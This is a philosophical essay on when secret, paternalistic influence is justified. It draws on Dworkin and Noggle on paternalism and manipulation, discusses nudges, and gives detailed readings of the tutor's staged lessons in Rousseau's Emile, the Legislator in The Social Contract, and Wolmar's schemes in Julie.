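# When is undisclosed influence over people justified by their own welfare?

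## What counts as secretly influencing someone for their own good?

Influence is undisclosed when the influencer keeps its existence, method, aim or source from the person being influenced. People use it on friends, patients, pupils, customers and citizens, and often defend it as being for the other person's good. For example, a doctor hides a grim diagnosis to spare a patient from depression. The police tell a widow that her husband died instantly in a crash when he died slowly. A wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband she fears may kill himself. Whether the benefit justifies the secrecy is a question of moral philosophy, discussed in an old literature on education and politics and a newer one in medical ethics, law and behavioural economics.

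The usual name for interfering with people for their own sake is paternalism. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who discusses cases like these in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions for it. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing (or omitting) Z when:

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X acts without Y's consent;
- X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

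Autonomy means a person's capacity to run their life by their own values and reasoning, and also their claim that others let them do so.

None of the three conditions requires force or a threat. Dworkin counts lying as a clear case of interference, along with withholding information that a person has a right to have. The consent condition is also easier to meet than it looks, because it requires only that the person hasn't consented, not that they have refused. Dworkin mentions the case of someone who doesn't know what is happening and so has neither agreed nor objected. Dworkin's opening definition is of interference "against their will", which fits secret influence less well, since people may have formed no will about something they don't know about. A well-meant lie can therefore meet all three conditions even while the person who believes it feels free.

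The interference condition is the hardest to apply. Dworkin leaves open whether hiding the pills limits the husband's liberty or autonomy at all. He refers to information that a person "has a right to have", so some cases of silence cannot be classified without first settling the moral question of whether the person has a right to the information. Some lies also seem to affect no decision, such as the one the police told the widow, who was not about to choose anything. Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, suggests that this lie may still interfere with her autonomy if autonomy means governing one's own life, because it distorts her picture of her life and so weakens her control over it.

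### Manipulation, coercion and persuasion

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle imagines that Irving wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. Reasoning with her has failed, and he won't use force. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag, threaten to sulk, or get her to doubt her own judgment until she relies on his. People commonly call all of these manipulation.

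None of these forms of influence is coercion, which works by force or by threats so serious that nobody could reasonably expect the target to resist. They aren't rational persuasion either. Noggle (2021) explains in *Manipulation in Politics* that rational persuasion can also turn people from what they meant to do, but it does so by helping them align their decisions with the facts and their own deeper aims. Manipulation redirects people without that help.

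A wide range of influence falls between coercion and persuasion, though, and not all of it is manipulation. Someone who wears a good suit to an interview neither argues nor threatens, and hardly anyone would accuse them of manipulating the panel. A workable definition of manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think needs justification. It is paternalistic when the manipulator means to benefit the target. Philosophers disagree about more exact definitions, and most of their proposals fall into three families.

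Some hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as popular accounts describe, because it would change people's behaviour without deliberation playing any part. A strict version of this definition excludes all of Irving's tactics, since Tonya deliberates throughout. A looser version that covers every non-rational influence includes wearing a suit to an interview and putting graphic warnings on cigarettes.

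Trickery accounts start from characters like Shakespeare's Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs and groundless suspicion. On this view, the manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to its object, or a bad reason that seems good. Nagging and emotional blackmail are difficult cases for this view because they need not mislead anyone.

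Nagging fits pressure accounts easily, because they place manipulation between persuasion and coercion on a scale of force. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who agrees to take a drug because refusing would upset the doctor, not because the doctor has made a convincing case. Most writers on pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate. Some philosophers therefore settle for defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure, while others, such as Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any definition will fit all the cases.

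These disputes have mattered most in practice when applied to nudges, a term from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice looks to them, without removing options or changing costs much. For example, a cafeteria manager puts the healthy food at eye level, or an employer enrols staff in a pension plan automatically and lets them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein call this paternalism because it aims at people's good as they themselves see it. Dworkin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that "benevolence" would do just as well, because a warning label on a cigarette packet counts as a nudge and interferes with nobody's liberty or autonomy.

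Whether nudges manipulate people is a separate question. Defenders of nudges sometimes point out that steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon must mention first either the 90 per cent who survive an operation or the 10 per cent who die. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle replies with the example of a man on a packed subway train who can't help bumping into people, and who uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the closing door. The example shows that deliberate steering isn't excused just because some steering is unavoidable. It doesn't settle whether the cafeteria manager manipulates diners, since the rival loses an interview and the diners lose nothing so obvious.

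Many people would say that secrecy is essential to manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, disputes the link between secrecy and manipulation. A patient on the operating table doesn't notice what an assisting nurse does to her, but the nurse isn't manipulating her. The nurse isn't trying to hide anything, however, so the police and the widow are a better example. The police deceive her on purpose, but Stokke observes that it is unclear whether they manipulate her.

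Manipulation can also happen in full view. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her how sick with fear her parents will be, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels. This is paternalistic manipulation, but Mike conceals nothing, and Janice may understand exactly what he is doing. Klenk also argues that if manipulation had to stay hidden, the same act would no longer count as manipulation if the target saw through it by luck. A defender of the hidden-influence view could answer this second argument by requiring only *attempted* concealment, but Mike would still be a counterexample because he doesn't try to conceal anything.

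### What an influencer can conceal

Someone who influences others can hide the fact that they are doing so, how the influence works, what it is for, or who is behind it, and can hide one of these while disclosing another. In one experiment, workers paid for their coffee more often when a painting of a pair of eyes hung above the office coffee pot. Most of those the researchers questioned had not noticed the painting or saw no connection with paying, so they were unaware of the influence. Diners in a cafeteria can see that some dishes are at eye level without knowing that the manager put them there to improve their diet. An employer could announce that automatic enrolment is meant to raise pension saving without explaining that it works because people tend to stick with whatever arrangement they already have.

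Dworkin, from whose discussion these examples come, does not treat the identity of the influencer as a separate item, but Pelle Hansen, who studies nudging, does. In his notes for a 2017 panel on its ethics, Hansen calls a nudge non-transparent when the people it affects cannot work out who designed it, what it is intended to do or how it works. In a case of Danny Scoccia's, which Stokke discusses, a father openly pays his teenage son $50 for every random drug test the boy takes and passes. If we changed the case so that the father let his son believe the money came from the boy's grandmother, the son would still know that somebody was influencing him, how and for what purpose, and would be mistaken only about who it was.

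Hansen also holds that a transparent nudge is never manipulation. This follows from his definition of manipulation as the use of underhanded, deceptive or abusive tactics. Anyone who thinks that Mike manipulates Janice has reason to want a broader definition.

How secret an influence is also depends on who receives it. *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness* (Ivanković and Engelen, 2019) distinguishes influences that people do detect from those they merely could. A letter from the tax office saying that most citizens have already filed their returns appeals openly to conformity, but some recipients recognise the appeal at once and others never do.

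### Kinds of wrongness

Philosophers who agree that manipulation is wrong may still disagree about what kind of wrong it is. A second story about Irving and Tonya illustrates the disagreement. Tonya has decided, after her own reflection, to leave an abusive partner, but now she is tempted to go back. Irving makes her more afraid than the facts warrant, and she stays away.

Few philosophers think manipulation is *absolutely* wrong, but if it is, Irving acted wrongly however much misery he spared her. If it is *pro tanto* wrong, the manipulation counts against what he did, but her safety and her own earlier decision can outweigh it. If it is only *prima facie* wrong, we presume that manipulating people is wrong, but the circumstances can cancel that presumption, and then nothing about the act is wrong.

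The last two views can both approve of what Irving did, but they differ if a long, honest conversation would have worked equally well. On the pro tanto view, he ought to have had the conversation. On the prima facie view, if the presumption against manipulation has lapsed, he had no moral reason to prefer it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle finds it plausible that the honest route would have been better, which favours the pro tanto view, at least for people who share that judgment. Marcia Baron combines the two views. She holds that bluffing in a game isn't wrong at all, because the setting cancels the presumption, while manipulation outside such settings is wrong to a degree that other considerations can outweigh. Writers don't always keep the two terms distinct. Dworkin calls lying pro tanto wrong and, in the next sentence, calls paternalistic lies prima facie wrong.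 Any of these verdicts also requires an explanation of why manipulation is wrong when it benefits the target, and there are several rival explanations.

### The fitness app

Imagine a fitness app for new runners. A beginner's pace improves by 3 per cent over her first month, but the app reports an improvement of 5 per cent. The company's designers believe that beginners who see quick progress keep running, and that she will be healthier if she keeps running.

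Stokke describes a similar case, in which a doctor tells a patient that she will almost certainly go blind unless she exercises and sleeps more, though the doctor knows that the risk is minuscule. Stokke regards this as paternalistic manipulation. The app uses encouragement instead of fear, and its falsehood is much smaller, but in both cases somebody plants a false belief to produce healthy behaviour.

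The inflated figure distorts the information the beginner uses to decide how to train, and she has not agreed to it. Dworkin's remaining condition, that the company act only for her sake, fails if it also inflates the figures because satisfied users renew their subscriptions, though Dworkin himself wonders whether "only" is too strict. The false figure is also not a nudge in the ordinary sense. Showing her best week in large type would be one, because it changes only how the facts are presented. She knows who makes the app and that it is there to keep her running, but the company conceals how it does so.

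People who defend such influence usually appeal to one or more of three conditions. The disclosure condition requires that the influence be revealed, or be fit to be revealed, to some audience at some time. This leaves open whether the company must tell the beginner that it rounds her progress upwards, and if so, whether it must tell her before she signs up or after the habit has formed. A general notice that the app uses "motivational feedback" might be enough. It might also be enough that the company could defend the practice in public if asked, which is roughly what philosophers call a publicity test.

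The power condition requires that the influencer's power be limited, accountable or free of self-interest. Schmidt's *The Power to Nudge* (2017) reports critics' complaint that nudges are less conspicuous than taxes and mandates, and so harder to bring under individual and democratic control. The critics have governments in mind, but a similar complaint could be made about a company that adjusts figures nobody outside can check. Who could find out how much it inflates them, and make it stop? Does it matter that the company earns more when she stays?

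Finally, the welfare condition requires that the influence make the person better off by a stated standard. That standard could be the runner's fitness or her own judgement of her life, and the two may conflict if she would rather have accurate figures and run a little less. If she learns a year later that the figures were inflated and is glad of it, it is unclear whether her approval counts in the company's favour, because a year of flattering numbers helped make her someone who approves.

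## What did Rousseau's tutor hide from his pupil, and why?

In *Emile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined a tutor who shapes a whole person over some twenty years, not just one habit over a few months as the fitness company does. The book is half treatise and half novel. Its narrator, a tutor also called Jean-Jacques, raises an invented boy named Emile in the country, from infancy until he finds a wife, and wants him to become a man who judges for himself. The tutor stages much of what happens to Emile because he thinks nobody can be master of a child without being master of everything around the child. He even chooses their village because the people there will want to oblige him and will behave in front of the boy as he wishes.

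### The staged lessons

Emile's lesson about property begins when he watches the gardener at work and wants to grow something himself. The tutor helps him plant beans, digging for him and pretending to do it for his own pleasure. They water the beans every day, and the tutor tells Emile that the plants belong to him because he has put his time and labour into them. One day they find the beans pulled up and the soil dug over, and Emile cries. The gardener, Robert, did it, and he is angrier than they are because they planted their beans where he had already sown some precious Maltese melons. The tutor apologises and asks for a corner of the garden. Robert agrees, but warns that he will dig up the beans if they touch his melons again. Emile learns that working a piece of land first gives someone a claim to it, having had his own work ruined and found that he had ruined Robert's.

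Another child, who keeps breaking windows, is locked in a dark room that has none. He howls for hours. A servant refuses to let him out, saying that he has windows to protect too. Eventually someone suggests that the boy offer a deal. He sends for the tutor and promises to break no more windows if he is let out. The tutor accepts at once and asks the boy why he didn't think of it sooner. With Emile, too, the tutor makes sure that any agreement seems to be the boy's own idea.

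The tutor also recalls a spoilt boy he looked after for a few weeks, who expected adults to stop what they were doing whenever he wanted to go out. One day the tutor proposed a walk while the boy was absorbed in a favourite game, and let him refuse. The next day the boy wanted to go out, and the tutor pretended to be busy. When the boy said he would go alone, his footman, following instructions, refused to go with him. In the street he heard neighbours say that he must be a naughty child whose family had turned him out, and boys of his own age made fun of him. A friend of the tutor's, posing as a stranger, followed him at a distance and brought him home, ashamed, within half an hour. His father met him on the stairs and told him that the next time he went out by himself he should not come back.

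The tutor had arranged all of this with the father's consent. He refused to take the boy out for the rest of the day in case the boy guessed that they had been playing with him. The boy never threatened to go out alone again.

By Book III Emile is about thirteen and his lessons have turned to science. At a fair he sees a conjuror make a wax duck follow a piece of bread across a basin of water. He and the tutor build their own duck around a magnetised needle, then go back the same evening with iron hidden in a piece of bread. The conjuror's duck follows Emile's hand and the crowd cheers. The conjuror invites him to perform again the next day, and Emile asks everyone he meets to come and watch. This time the duck swims away from him. The conjuror takes the iron out of the bread in front of the audience, then leads the duck with the same bread, with his glove, with his fingertip and finally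 by voice alone.

The next morning the conjuror comes to their door and mildly complains that they have tried to rob an honest man of his living. He shows them that a boy under the table works the trick with a strong magnet. He refuses their money and scolds the tutor for not warning his pupil. Emile has learned that showing off can have bad consequences and that magnets act through solid objects. Later he notices that a floating duck always comes to rest pointing the same way, so he can use it as a compass.

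A critic of the book thought it ridiculous that a conjuror would fear competition from a child and lecture the child's tutor. Rousseau replied in a footnote that the scene was staged and the conjuror had learned his part in advance, so the scolding was an act too. He added that he wasn't writing for people who expected to be told everything. Once Emile has seen the magnet, he thinks he understands the trick. His explanation is true, but it also makes him less likely to wonder why the conjuror came to the door. The footnote is a reason to suspect that Robert, the gardener, was acting too. Rousseau never says he was, but the tutor had decided beforehand to teach Emile about property by giving him something of his own.

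The most famous of these lessons takes place near the town of Montmorency. Emile interrupts work on the position of the forest north of the town to ask what use it is. The tutor concedes that he may have a point and drops the subject. The next day he suggests a walk before breakfast, and by noon Emile is hungry and crying in the forest because he thinks they are lost. The tutor knows that only a thicket hides the town, but he asks Emile what they should do and whether he supposes his companion is any better off. Then he leads him through the problem. If the forest is north of the town, the town must be south of the forest. Shadows at midday point north, so they take a path in the opposite direction and find the town. Emile decides that astronomy is useful after all. The tutor has been careful not to say so first, because he thinks Emile would have forgotten a lecture by the following day.

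In each case the pupil knows what happened to him but not that anybody planned it. The lessons differ in how much they depend on the deception. The physics in these scenes is sound, but the moral lessons rely on experiences that the tutor manufactured. The runner's 5 per cent is false, whereas Montmorency really is south of the forest and magnets really do act through tables. If Emile found out about the conjuror, he would still have his compass. But the boy in the street drew his conclusions about the world from neighbours who were performing for him, so if he learned the truth he would have to throw out much of his evidence.

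### Why the tutor hides his will

The tutor takes so much trouble because of a theory about dependence that Rousseau sets out in Book II. People depend on things and on one another. Dependence on things comes from nature and has no moral character, so it doesn't harm freedom or breed vices. Dependence on people comes from society and breeds every vice, corrupting master and slave alike. Children are too weak to do without adults, but they react differently to different limits, because human beings accept necessity patiently and resent another person's ill will. A child who is told that there is no more of something will accept it, unless he suspects that it isn't true.

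Open commands therefore do harm whoever wins. If the adult wins, the child learns to disobey in secret and lie about it, because lying is how the weak escape punishment. If the child wins, he becomes a little tyrant who treats every refusal as rebellion, and he will suffer when he meets people who don't have to obey him. A constant dispute over which of them is master does the most harm.

Rousseau also doesn't think that the adult can explain himself instead. He believes reason is the last of the faculties to develop, and that a teacher who appeals to it too early is really relying on the child's greed, fear or vanity. He imagines an adult telling a child not to do something because it is wrong. The adult says it is wrong because adults forbid it, and that the child will be punished if he does it. The child replies that he will do it in secret and lie. The adult says he mustn't lie because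 lying is wrong, which again raises the question of what makes something wrong.

This matters because Irving was less justified in frightening Tonya if an honest conversation would have worked, and Rousseau denies that the tutor has that option. But Rousseau goes too far even by his own account, because he accepts that children reason very well about whatever affects their immediate well-being. A boy who can work out the way home from the shadows could probably also follow an explanation of why he shouldn't plant beans where someone else has planted melons. The argument would then support concealment only when the child really can't understand the reasons.

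In Book III Rousseau adds an objection to open paternalism that doesn't depend on the child's resentment. Adults like to tell children that what they ask is for the child's good, though the child can't understand it yet. A child who gets used to hearing this will grow up to be fooled by every charlatan who says the same thing. Emile is therefore to do nothing just because someone told him to. On this argument, the tutor hides his guidance so that Emile won't get used to submitting to authority and will be hard to guide later. Emile also understands better what he has found out for himself.

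The tutor gives no orders. If Emile shouldn't do something, the tutor prevents it without giving reasons. He grants what he means to grant at the first request, and never goes back on a refusal. He is open about being the stronger of the two, because Emile must know that he is weak and at the tutor's mercy. But Emile must not come to think that the limits on him depend on what another person happens to want.

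Later in Book II, Rousseau describes the same method from the tutor's side, and it sounds much less benign. The pupil should always believe he is the master, while the tutor really is. Rousseau says no subjection is so perfect as one that keeps the appearance of freedom, because it captures the will itself. The child should do only what he wants, but want only what the tutor wants him to do. He should never take a step the tutor hasn't foreseen, or open his mouth without the tutor knowing what he will say.

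This passage is hard to reconcile with the theory of dependence, because Emile depends on a man who controls the things around him as well as on the things themselves. If that is harmless, then people must be corrupted by perceiving another's will rather than by being subject to it. This is plausible for some vices, since a boy can't resent or flatter a will he can't see, and has no reason to lie to it.

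It is less plausible for the others. Rousseau holds that dependence on people corrupts the master as well, and the tutor knows that he is the master. The political remedy for dependence is also quite unlike the tutor's. Rousseau wants laws as inflexible as the laws of nature, which no human force could overcome, whereas the tutor can change the necessities he imposes whenever he likes. Rousseau even recommends these necessities partly because a child doesn't know the limits of the possible, so an adult can widen or narrow those limits around him at will. The tutor binds himself by never taking back a refusal, but he still chooses what to refuse.

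The method also fails if the child sees through it, so the tutor has a reason to lie to protect his reputation for honesty. Rousseau advises him to admit his mistakes to his pupil, and even to confess to faults he doesn't have when he can't make his reasons clear, so that the pupil will never doubt him.

### The accounts in Book IV

The tutor changes his approach when Emile's sexual desires awaken, which he has managed to delay until Emile is about twenty. Until then, Rousseau admits, the tutor has got his way "by force or guile", because Emile knew nothing of authority or duty. Now he must treat Emile as a man and a friend, and reverse everything he did to guide him as a child, restraining him through knowledge instead of ignorance.

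The tutor gives Emile an account of how each of them has spent his time, what each has done and what they owe each other. He tells Emile about sex, the dangers ahead of him, how far the tutor can still help and where Emile must help himself. An account of what the tutor has done could include the gardener and the conjuror, but Rousseau doesn't mention them here, and Emile shows no sign in his reply of having heard about them.

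The tutor prepares this conversation as carefully as any of the lessons. He takes Emile away from the towns and has him hunt until he is too tired to daydream. He picks the time and the place, with rocks, woods and mountains as witnesses. Then, talking about himself for once, he tells Emile that he is his tutor's child and handiwork, and that disappointing his tutor's hopes will send the older man grey-haired and grieving to his grave. Janice's father used the same kind of pressure to keep her out of New York, and neither man hid anything.

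The tutor predicts Emile's answer almost word for word. Emile will beg him to take back the authority he is laying down. The tutor once held it because Emile was weak, and Emile now gives it to him freely, asking him to "compel me to be my own master" and to protect him from his own passions. The tutor should not accept too quickly. He should warn Emile that he will come to hate this promise, like Ulysses shouting at his crew to untie him when he heard the Sirens. The tutor makes Emile press him to accept so that Emile can't complain later of being taken by surprise. Once they have agreed, the tutor promises to be gentle and to give his reasons whenever Emile is calm enough to hear them, provided that Emile obeys first and asks afterwards.

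If we take this agreement at face value, protecting Emile from his passions is no longer paternalism in Dworkin's sense, because he has consented to it. Such arrangements are normal between adults. Someone trying to stop drinking may ask a friend to take the bottle away, even if he objects at the time.

But by his own reckoning, the tutor spent fifteen years producing the person who consents, and he thinks a teacher whose pupil doesn't reach this point has only himself to blame. This leaves open how much Emile's approval can prove about his welfare, as well as his consent. Emile knows more than he did, but he is no harder to steer. Rousseau writes that the tutor allows him a "show of freedom", but that Emile was never more completely under control, because he now obeys of his own free will. The tutor used to stay beside him at every moment, and can now leave him alone because he controls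 him all the time. This is very close to the passage in Book II about captured wills.

### How Emile meets Sophie

The tutor keeps hiding things from Emile even after their agreement. He is about to take Emile to Paris and wants to protect him from the women there, so he tells him that his heart needs a companion and that they will look for her together. For the purposes of this plan, she is imaginary. The tutor describes her as having virtues and also faults, which he chooses to suit Emile and help correct Emile's own. He suggests, smiling, that they call her Sophie.

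Rousseau insists that the tutor wouldn't lie by telling Emile that Sophie, his future wife, really exists. When Emile asks, the tutor will neither confirm nor deny it, and Emile will become certain that she exists and that someone is keeping her from him for now. The tutor counts on this false belief, which he produces without saying anything untrue. Whether or not she exists, Emile will compare the women of Paris with her and find them immodest.

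The search in Paris fails, and Emile and his tutor leave the city on foot. After some days they lose their way among hills and valleys, much as they did at Montmorency. A peasant gives them dinner and mentions some kind people on the other side of the hill. They arrive in the evening, soaked by the rain, and find a fire burning and dry clothes laid out. Emile says their hosts seem to have been expecting them. The tutor replies that people who see few strangers are always hospitable. At supper a girl comes in and takes the fifth place at the table. When her mother calls her Sophie, Emile is startled. He looks at his tutor and seems to beg for guidance while there is still time, because if his heart is deceived now he will never get over it.

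The tutor intends to let Emile fall in love with Sophie. Her mother smiles at "the success of our schemes", and the meeting is accidental only "so far as he knows". That night the tutor warns Emile that it is foolish to lose his head over a coincidence of names. He expects the warning to make Emile keener, and it does.

Emile agreed to let the tutor defend him against his passions. The tutor now arouses one, for a girl he has chosen, and when Emile remarks on something that might have revealed the plan, the tutor answers with a generalisation about hospitality. The agreement doesn't cover this. The tutor also can't say that Emile is not yet able to reason, since he has told Emile that he will treat him as a man and give him reasons. Rousseau could still argue that love doesn't survive explanation. He calls it a fancy and an illusion, and a young man who knew his tutor had chosen the girl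 might well refuse to look at her. But parents of the time arranged marriages openly, and a son who knew about the arrangement could at least object to it.

### Independence or control

The text of *Emile* supports reading it either as a programme for real independence or as a description of control so complete that the pupil can't see it.

Emile's education can be read as making him independent. By the end he can find his way, make his own instruments and earn his living with his hands, and he doesn't care what fashionable people think of him. The tutor says he wants to form Emile's judgment rather than teach him the tutor's own. On religion he leads Emile only as far as reason can take him. He says he has no right to guide Emile to any faith beyond that, and that Emile must choose for himself if he wants one. Rousseau also admits early in the book that a teacher's power over a child is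 largely illusory, since nobody can direct every word and action of everyone the child meets. On this reading, the staged lessons are temporary aids, and the remark about perfect subjection describes a phase that Emile outgrows.

The tutor's own descriptions of his success support the other reading. Emile at twenty is docile, and the tutor is proud of it. In the days after the supper, he says that he guides Emile's passion towards what is honourable, so that Emile's inclinations follow without his noticing. If the hidden guidance were meant to be temporary, we would expect the tutor to use it less as Emile's reason grows, but he goes from using it to teach Emile about magnets to using it to choose his wife.

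I think each reading is right about a different part of Emile's life, because he learns to judge facts for himself but depends on the tutor for what he wants. At Montmorency he learns a method for finding his way that he can use again without the tutor, and even use to catch the tutor's mistake if he ever points the wrong way. Emile has no such way to check the portrait of Sophie, because the tutor designed both the ideal and the meeting.

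Rousseau's *Emile, ou de l'éducation* also includes a young man who does find out how somebody managed him. He is a penniless runaway in Italy, and a poor priest takes him in. The priest has him copy extracts from good books to wean him off idleness, and pretends to need them so that the young man will feel useful and begin to respect himself. The narrator then admits that he was the runaway. He knows about the pretence and is grateful for it. The priest has much less power than Emile's tutor and keeps a much smaller secret. He also later confides in the young man and explains his beliefs, asking him only to consult his own heart as he listens.

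Rousseau never finished his sequel, *Emile and Sophie, or the Solitaries*, which a Geneva edition of 1782 places after the last books of *Emile*. In the sequel, the tutor has gone, and the couple move to Paris and drift apart. Sophie becomes pregnant by another man, and Emile leaves her. He works as a craftsman and eventually becomes a slave in Algiers, where he reflects that he has lost less than one might think, because he has always been subject to necessity.

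Emile bears slavery better than most people would, because he was trained from infancy to accept what he can't change. But the marriage that the tutor arranged so carefully fails soon after the tutor leaves. The secrecy can't fairly take all the blame, since openly arranged and freely chosen marriages fail too, and an unfinished novel isn't evidence of how real pupils turn out. Still, the story suggests that Rousseau had doubts about how Emile would manage in a world that nobody had arranged for him.

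## What did Rousseau allow when the people influenced were adults?

Rousseau excused the tutor's secrecy mainly because a child can't yet follow reasons. Most adults can, so influencing them in secret needs some other excuse. He wrote about a lawgiver who tells a new people that his laws come from the gods, and about a landowner who manages the feelings of his wife, her former lover and his servants. Late in life he also wrote down his own rules about lying, which are stricter than any these characters follow.

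### The Legislator

In *The Social Contract*, published the same year as *Emile*, Rousseau argues that laws bind people only when they express the general will, which is roughly what the citizens as a body want for their common good. But people who have never lived under good laws judge every plan of government by their private interests, and they can't see what they would gain from the sacrifices that good laws demand. Good laws would teach them to value the common good, but they would already have to value it to adopt those laws. Rousseau therefore brings in the Legislator, a man of extraordinary wisdom who drafts the laws and has to get the people to accept them.

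The Legislator cannot use force, and nobody would understand his arguments. He therefore needs an authority capable of "constraining without violence and persuading without convincing", in the Standard Ebooks translation of *The Legislator*. "Constraining" is a little strong, since Rousseau's verb in *Du contrat social* is *entraîner*, which is closer to carrying people along. The Legislator gains this authority by crediting the gods with his own wisdom. People who think their laws come from heaven will submit to them as they submit to the laws of nature, and so, Rousseau says, will "obey freely". Rousseau is applying the theory of dependence from *Emile* to adults, who also find a limit easier to bear when they see no human will behind it.

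The Legislator presents the laws openly, and everyone knows he wants the people to adopt them. He hides only who wrote them. Rousseau also puts limits on him and gives a reason for each.

The Legislator holds no office and can't give anyone orders. Rousseau thinks that a man who controlled both the laws and the people would write laws to serve his own passions. Lycurgus gave up his throne before he gave his country its laws, and most Greek towns asked foreigners to write theirs. Rome gave the same people the power to make laws and to rule, and it nearly perished. This is an early version of the power condition. It removes one motive for abusing the people's trust, because the Legislator can't use his own laws to collect taxes or punish anyone. Other motives remain, since Rousseau's ideal lawgiver looks forward to a distant glory and a foreigner might take a bribe.

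The people must also vote on the laws, and they can't give up this right even if they want to. Only the general will can bind them, and nobody can be sure that one man's will agrees with it until the people have voted freely. Rousseau quotes the decemvirs, who drew up laws for Rome, telling the Romans that nothing they proposed could become law without the people's consent.

The vote is supposed to make the laws the people's own and to test whether the Legislator has judged their good correctly. The story about the gods weakens it in both respects, because it gives citizens a false reason to vote for a law, and a much stronger one than thinking the law is wise. Voters could still throw out a law that plainly hurt them, so the right to refuse is worth something. But if most of them vote yes out of piety, we learn little from the result about whether the laws are good.

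Rousseau seems to have worried about something close to this. Canon's *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (2022) compares the published book with an early draft, the Geneva Manuscript. In the draft, the people learn what the general will is only through the Legislator's laws, so they have no independent way to judge him. Rousseau cut several of the passages that had this result, dropped the statement that the Legislator must "mutilate" the human constitution, and added the words of the decemvirs. Canon concludes that in the published version, once the state is founded, the citizens have to work out their common good for themselves by weighing reasons and voting. However, the Legislator in that version still claims to speak for the gods.

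Rousseau adds that a trick isn't enough to found a state. Anyone can carve stone tablets, buy an oracle or train a bird to whisper in his ear. He may gather a band of fools, but what he sets up will die with him, because only wisdom can bind people together for long. Rousseau's evidence is that the laws of Judaism and Islam had lasted for centuries. This test doesn't protect the people who have to vote, since they can't wait centuries to find out whether they are dealing with a sage or a fraud. Bad laws can also last a long time if they suit whoever is strong enough to keep them in force.

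A bigger gap in the safeguards is that the people vote on the Legislator's regulations but not on his secret work, which Rousseau thinks matters more. In a later passage of *The Social Contract*, quoted in Knee's *Agir sur les coeurs* (1987), Rousseau says that the success of all the other laws depends on morals, customs and above all opinion. The great Legislator works on these in secret while he appears to confine himself to particular regulations.

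Some of this work could be quite mild. In his *Letter to d'Alembert* (1758), Rousseau says that French governments had failed to stop duelling because they opposed public opinion directly. The state had set up a Tribunal of the Marshals of France to suppress duels, and he would have preferred to call it a "court of honour". Men could then have settled their quarrels there in front of a public whose opinion mattered to them. As Knee reads the proposal, the ceremony takes the violence out of the quarrel without the rivals realising its effect on them. It resembles a nudge, and it is hard to see who would be worse off. But nothing in the method restricts it to good ends, and an official who can quietly change what people think honourable could use it for much worse purposes than saving lives.

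### Wolmar's cure

In the novel *Julie, or the New Heloise* (1761), Julie has a love affair with her tutor, Saint-Preux, but marries Wolmar, who knows about it. Years later, Wolmar invites Saint-Preux to their estate at Clarens and sets out to turn what is left of the love into friendship.

Wolmar explains in a letter to Julie's friend Claire that he thinks Saint-Preux loves the girl Julie used to be and confuses her with the married woman in front of him. He thinks that Saint-Preux would stop loving her if he lost the memory. Wolmar considers telling him this, but decides that using the mistake would cure him better than correcting it.

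He therefore brings the two of them together. According to Knee, he watches Saint-Preux much as he watches his own children and sets him tests. He knows that Saint-Preux badly wants to be well thought of, so he shows him complete trust to win his trust in return. He encourages the former lovers to show their affection openly so that it will weaken. He takes them back to the places where they had been happy together and lets them kiss in front of him. He also gets Claire to help with the staging, and justifies the deception by its virtuous purpose.

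Julie and Saint-Preux can see that Wolmar trusts them and hopes they will behave well, but not that his trust is part of a treatment. The secrecy is only partial, and the treatment leaves them freer in some ways than they would be with an ordinary jealous husband, who would have sent Saint-Preux away. But Rousseau's earlier excuses, that the people influenced are children or have never known good laws, don't apply to them. They are articulate adults who analyse their own feelings at great length, and Wolmar could have told them what he told Claire. He isn't disinterested either, because a husband has a good deal to gain if his wife stops loving another man.

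Julie's last letter suggests that the cure failed. She is dying after jumping into the lake to save her son, and she writes to Saint-Preux that she deceived herself for a long time. They had both believed she was cured, but she never stopped loving him. She says the illusion was good for her and is ending just when she no longer needs it. She also wonders whether she might have given way if she had lived one more day.

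Wolmar failed at what he was trying to do, because the love didn't turn into friendship. The result looks better judged by Julie's behaviour, since she stayed faithful to her husband and is thankful that the mistake lasted as long as it was useful. This is about as close as an adult in these books comes to later approval, where someone who was secretly influenced learns of it and endorses it. It still isn't very close, because Julie is grateful for a false belief about her own heart, which is different from approving of what Wolmar did without telling her. And if she really was one day from giving way, her good behaviour may have owed more to the timing of her death than to Wolmar.

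Knee even writes that the illusion Wolmar helped Julie build killed her. The plot doesn't support this, because she dies as a result of saving a child. He is more convincing when he says that Wolmar's methods work on children and servants but not on adults of this kind, and that Rousseau only hints at the failure and leaves readers to interpret it. Wolmar had thought that he was directing everyone in the house and that he alone had no illusions. By the end he is alone, and seems to be turning towards the religion he had only pretended to practise.

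### The servants at Clarens

Wolmar has more success with his servants. He gives them few rules, because he thinks rules tempt people to break them, and relies on customs he has quietly established. He sets the servants to compete with one another and pays them bonuses, so that each feels he is working for himself when he is working for the household. He also teaches them to see themselves through the eyes of the whole community, and above all to want the approval of their master and mistress. As Knee describes it, Wolmar wants them to imagine that they want everything he makes them do.

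Wolmar's system extends even to pleasures, and he carefully organises the festivities that accompany the work of the grape harvest. In the *Letter to d'Alembert*, Rousseau also advises, more generally, giving the people amusements that make them love their station and keep them from envying a more comfortable one. He argues that the days lost in this way will make the others worth more, and that somebody should preside over the people's pleasures, since this is the true way to put life into their work.

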